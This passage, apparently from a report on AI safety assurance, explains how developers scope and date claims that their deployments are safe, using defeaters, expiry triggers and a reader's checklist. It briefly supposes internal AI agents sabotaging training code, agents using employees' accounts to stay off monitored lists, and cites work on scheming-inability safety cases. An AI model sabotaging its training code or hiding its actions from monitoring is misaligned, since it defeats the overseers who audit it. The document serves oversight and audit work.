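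This is a good test for released models, but the word "known" limits it. Anthropic didn't know its filters were off. The reference model may also qualify because it was on the market before the Code's publication, even if it never went through the full assessment. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the missing work. The example developer would start about 60 deployments in that time, so its own claim should lapse immediately.

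A bounding claim also applies to each system separately, so the combined risk can be higher than the bound. If each of 50 deployments has at most a 1% chance of causing a serious incident this year, and incidents are independent, the chance of at least one could be as high as 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

Technical limits can partly replace the complete list that seems necessary for comparing the tested system with "every other system". If the access system lets only registered deployments edit training code, an unlisted deployment can't have more permission to edit that code than the tested one. The auditor then has to check that the limit works.

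### Completeness as a claim within a safety case

Safety cases usually leave completeness as an unstated assumption. The example developer could make it explicit in a case about sabotage by dividing the argument into two claims:

- **Safety:** Each of the 12 listed deployments is acceptably unlikely to sabotage the training code.
- **Completeness:** On September 30, no other deployment could change that code.

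Tests of the 12 support only the safety claim. To support the claim of completeness, the developer could match the access system's records to its register, trace every edit made in September to a listed deployment or an employee, and plant a few harmless deployments to see whether they appear in the records. That claim would also rest on assumptions, such as that all edits pass through one access system and that no agent can alter the system's records.

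The developer should then look for defeaters, which are facts or events that would weaken or overturn a claim. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, give the example of a drone that can fly safely in the current wind, unless there is unexpected turbulence higher up. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three kinds, each of which could affect the completeness claim:

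| Kind | What it challenges | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim itself | An unlisted agent edited the code in September | Trace every edit to its source |
| Undermining | The evidence | The access log stopped for two days | Look for gaps, and compare the log with a backup |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | Agents can use employees' accounts, so a list of agent accounts may omit some agents | Look for edits made faster than a person could type, and question the account holders |

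*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) recommends searching for defeaters systematically and also suggests counter-cases, which are structured arguments for the opposite conclusion. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case wrote three. A counter-case on completeness would be the best available argument that a thirteenth deployment exists, including where it might run, whose account it might use and which records would miss it.

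*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to gather evidence for or against each defeater, starting with the most significant. If a defeater turns out to be true, the developer can fix the problem, narrow the claim, or accept the remaining doubt. A named person should make the decision to accept it and be able to explain why. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* notes that DeepMind acknowledged several defeaters but neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why it was acceptable.

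Each defeater also needs a written record, or the next team will have to rediscover it. Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 things to document, including what revealed the defeater, which version of the system it affects, how well the remedy works, what risk remains, and what should cause someone to reopen the question.

### When the claim should lapse

Safety engineers have long known that a safety case can go out of date without anyone editing it. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) explains that changes to a system's design, operation or surroundings can invalidate the evidence. Denney, Pai and Habli proposed "dynamic" safety cases, which engineers update throughout a system's life. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, requires developers to track indicators that could show a safety claim is false, according to *Towards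 an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024).

For completeness, a useful indicator is the number of jobs each night that match no register entry. The example developer could declare its sabotage claim void if any of the following happened:

- a new deployment gained permission to change training code
- a job that touched the code remained unmatched for 24 hours
- the access log failed
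- someone changed the weights, tools or safeguards of one of the 12 deployments

The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code similarly calls for developers to state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview includes a section on observations that could change the company's assessment.

A claim also needs an expiry date, because an event that voids it has no effect if nobody notices. The flag that switched off Anthropic's filters also switched off the logging, so an instruction to reassess "if the filters stop" would not have helped. A requirement to retest the filters on every platform each quarter could have revealed the fault months earlier, but only if the list of platforms to test had included the feedback platforms.

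### Rewriting "our models have been assessed as safe"

Suppose the example developer publishes the sentence "Our models have been assessed as safe." It doesn't explain which models the company means, who assessed them, when, or for what harm. A reader could reasonably take it to cover all 60 deployments, although the company tested 10 and knows of only 58. An honest version might be:

> As of September 30, 2026, we had tested all 10 deployments that customers could reach. In each one, the risk of serious misuse by customers was within the limit set by our safety policy. We found no other external deployments in our customer accounts. Our main unit is the deployment, meaning a set of weights with particular tools, permissions, safeguards and users. The 10 we tested are 17% of the 58 deployments we know of, and they handled 80% of the inference we recorded in September, measured in computing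 operations. All 10 use the same set of weights, which is one of our 25 (4%). We derived all 25 from one pretraining run, so our coverage by pretraining run is 100%, but this doesn't mean we tested the other 24. We have tested none of the 12 internal deployments that can change our training code, and we make no claim about sabotage. To count our deployments, we compared our register with September's serving logs and billing records. The register had omitted 10 of the 58, and we have explained all but one of these omissions. Other deployments may be missing from all three records. This statement excludes our 48 known internal deployments, variants that other people run on their own computers, and anything we started or changed after September 30. It expires on December 31, 2026, or earlier if we change an external deployment's weights, tools or safeguards, discover another external deployment,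 or learn of a serious case of misuse.

This is a complete safety claim about the deployments that customers can reach, and it doesn't cover the rest. The unexplained omission weakens the claim only slightly, as long as customers can't use that deployment. It would be much more serious in a complete claim about sabotage, because the company would first have to establish whether the deployment could change training code.

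The coverage figures will go out of date faster than the test results. If the company starts 10 internal deployments a month and retires none, it will have about 88 by the end of December, and coverage will have fallen from 17% to 11%. Even then, the claim about the 10 external deployments could still be true.

### A checklist for accepting or rejecting a claim

A reader who has to rely on a claim should first write down the decision it is meant to support, then check these points:

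| Question | Reject the claim if |
|---|---|
| What harm does it cover? | It promises only that systems are "safe", or covers a different harm from the one that matters |
| Is it listed, bounding or complete? | The reader can't tell, or needs to know about systems outside a listed claim |
| What unit does it count? | The unit hides relevant differences, such as counting pretraining runs when the danger depends on permissions |
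| Is it still valid? | It has no date, has expired, or a voiding event has occurred |
| For a bounding claim, how does the tested system compare with the others? | The only argument is that it is the most capable |
| For a complete claim, who looked for missing systems, and where? | The developer only asked the people who wrote the list |
| What remains unexplained? | There is no answer, or an unexplained system might belong to the class in question |
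| What does it exclude? | It excludes a system that the decision depends on |
| Who accepted the remaining doubts? | Nobody did, or a serious defeater is still open |

Rejecting a claim means it can't support the decision at hand, not that the systems are dangerous. A business choosing a chatbot for its customers could accept the example developer's statement about misuse until the statement expires. An official deciding whether the developer's agents should work on its next model would have to reject the same statement, because it excludes all 12 relevant deployments.

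### Whether stated gaps punish candid developers

A developer that publishes its gaps may look worse than a rival that doesn't. In August, Anthropic disclosed the contractor problem and raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Axios ran a headline that Anthropic saw "AI risks rising". The Next Web led with the missing bioweapon filters, but also reported that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" and had raised the rating because of uncertainty. No rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so readers couldn't tell whether other companies had the same problem. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case acknowledged a related concern, that public criticism might discourage developers from sharing such documents.

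The objection is right about publicity, but a reader who uses the checklist would treat the two companies differently. Such a reader could draw a firm conclusion about the example developer's 10 external deployments from its statement, but should reject a rival's unqualified "our models are safe" because it supports no conclusion about any particular system. Regulators and large customers could reinforce this by requiring every developer to answer the same questions and recording each blank as "not stated". The first company to publish its gaps would still be at a disadvantage until others had to do the same.

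A developer also shouldn't get credit for safety just because it is candid. Admitting that nobody has tested the 12 deployments helps readers judge the company's claim, but it doesn't make those deployments any safer.

### Whether anyone reads long qualifications

The rewritten claim is more than 200 words longer than the original, and many people will read only its first sentence. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit reports follow a standard structure, with summaries for outsiders and full versions for boards, executives and sometimes regulators. A developer could do the same, as long as the summary includes the most important exclusion. For example:

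> We tested for the risk of serious misuse in the 10 deployments that customers can use. We have not tested our 48 known internal deployments, including 12 that can change the code that trains our next models.

A developer can check its summary by showing it to someone who hasn't read the full version and asking which systems the company tested. If the reader names any of the internal deployments, the summary needs rewriting.

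A more serious danger is that companies will fill in every field and nobody will check the answers. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that become bureaucratic exercises in confirming what a company already wanted to believe. Shorter wording wouldn't prevent that. It would help more if each quarter an auditor picked one sentence of the claim at random, such as the count of 58 deployments, and tried to prove it wrong.
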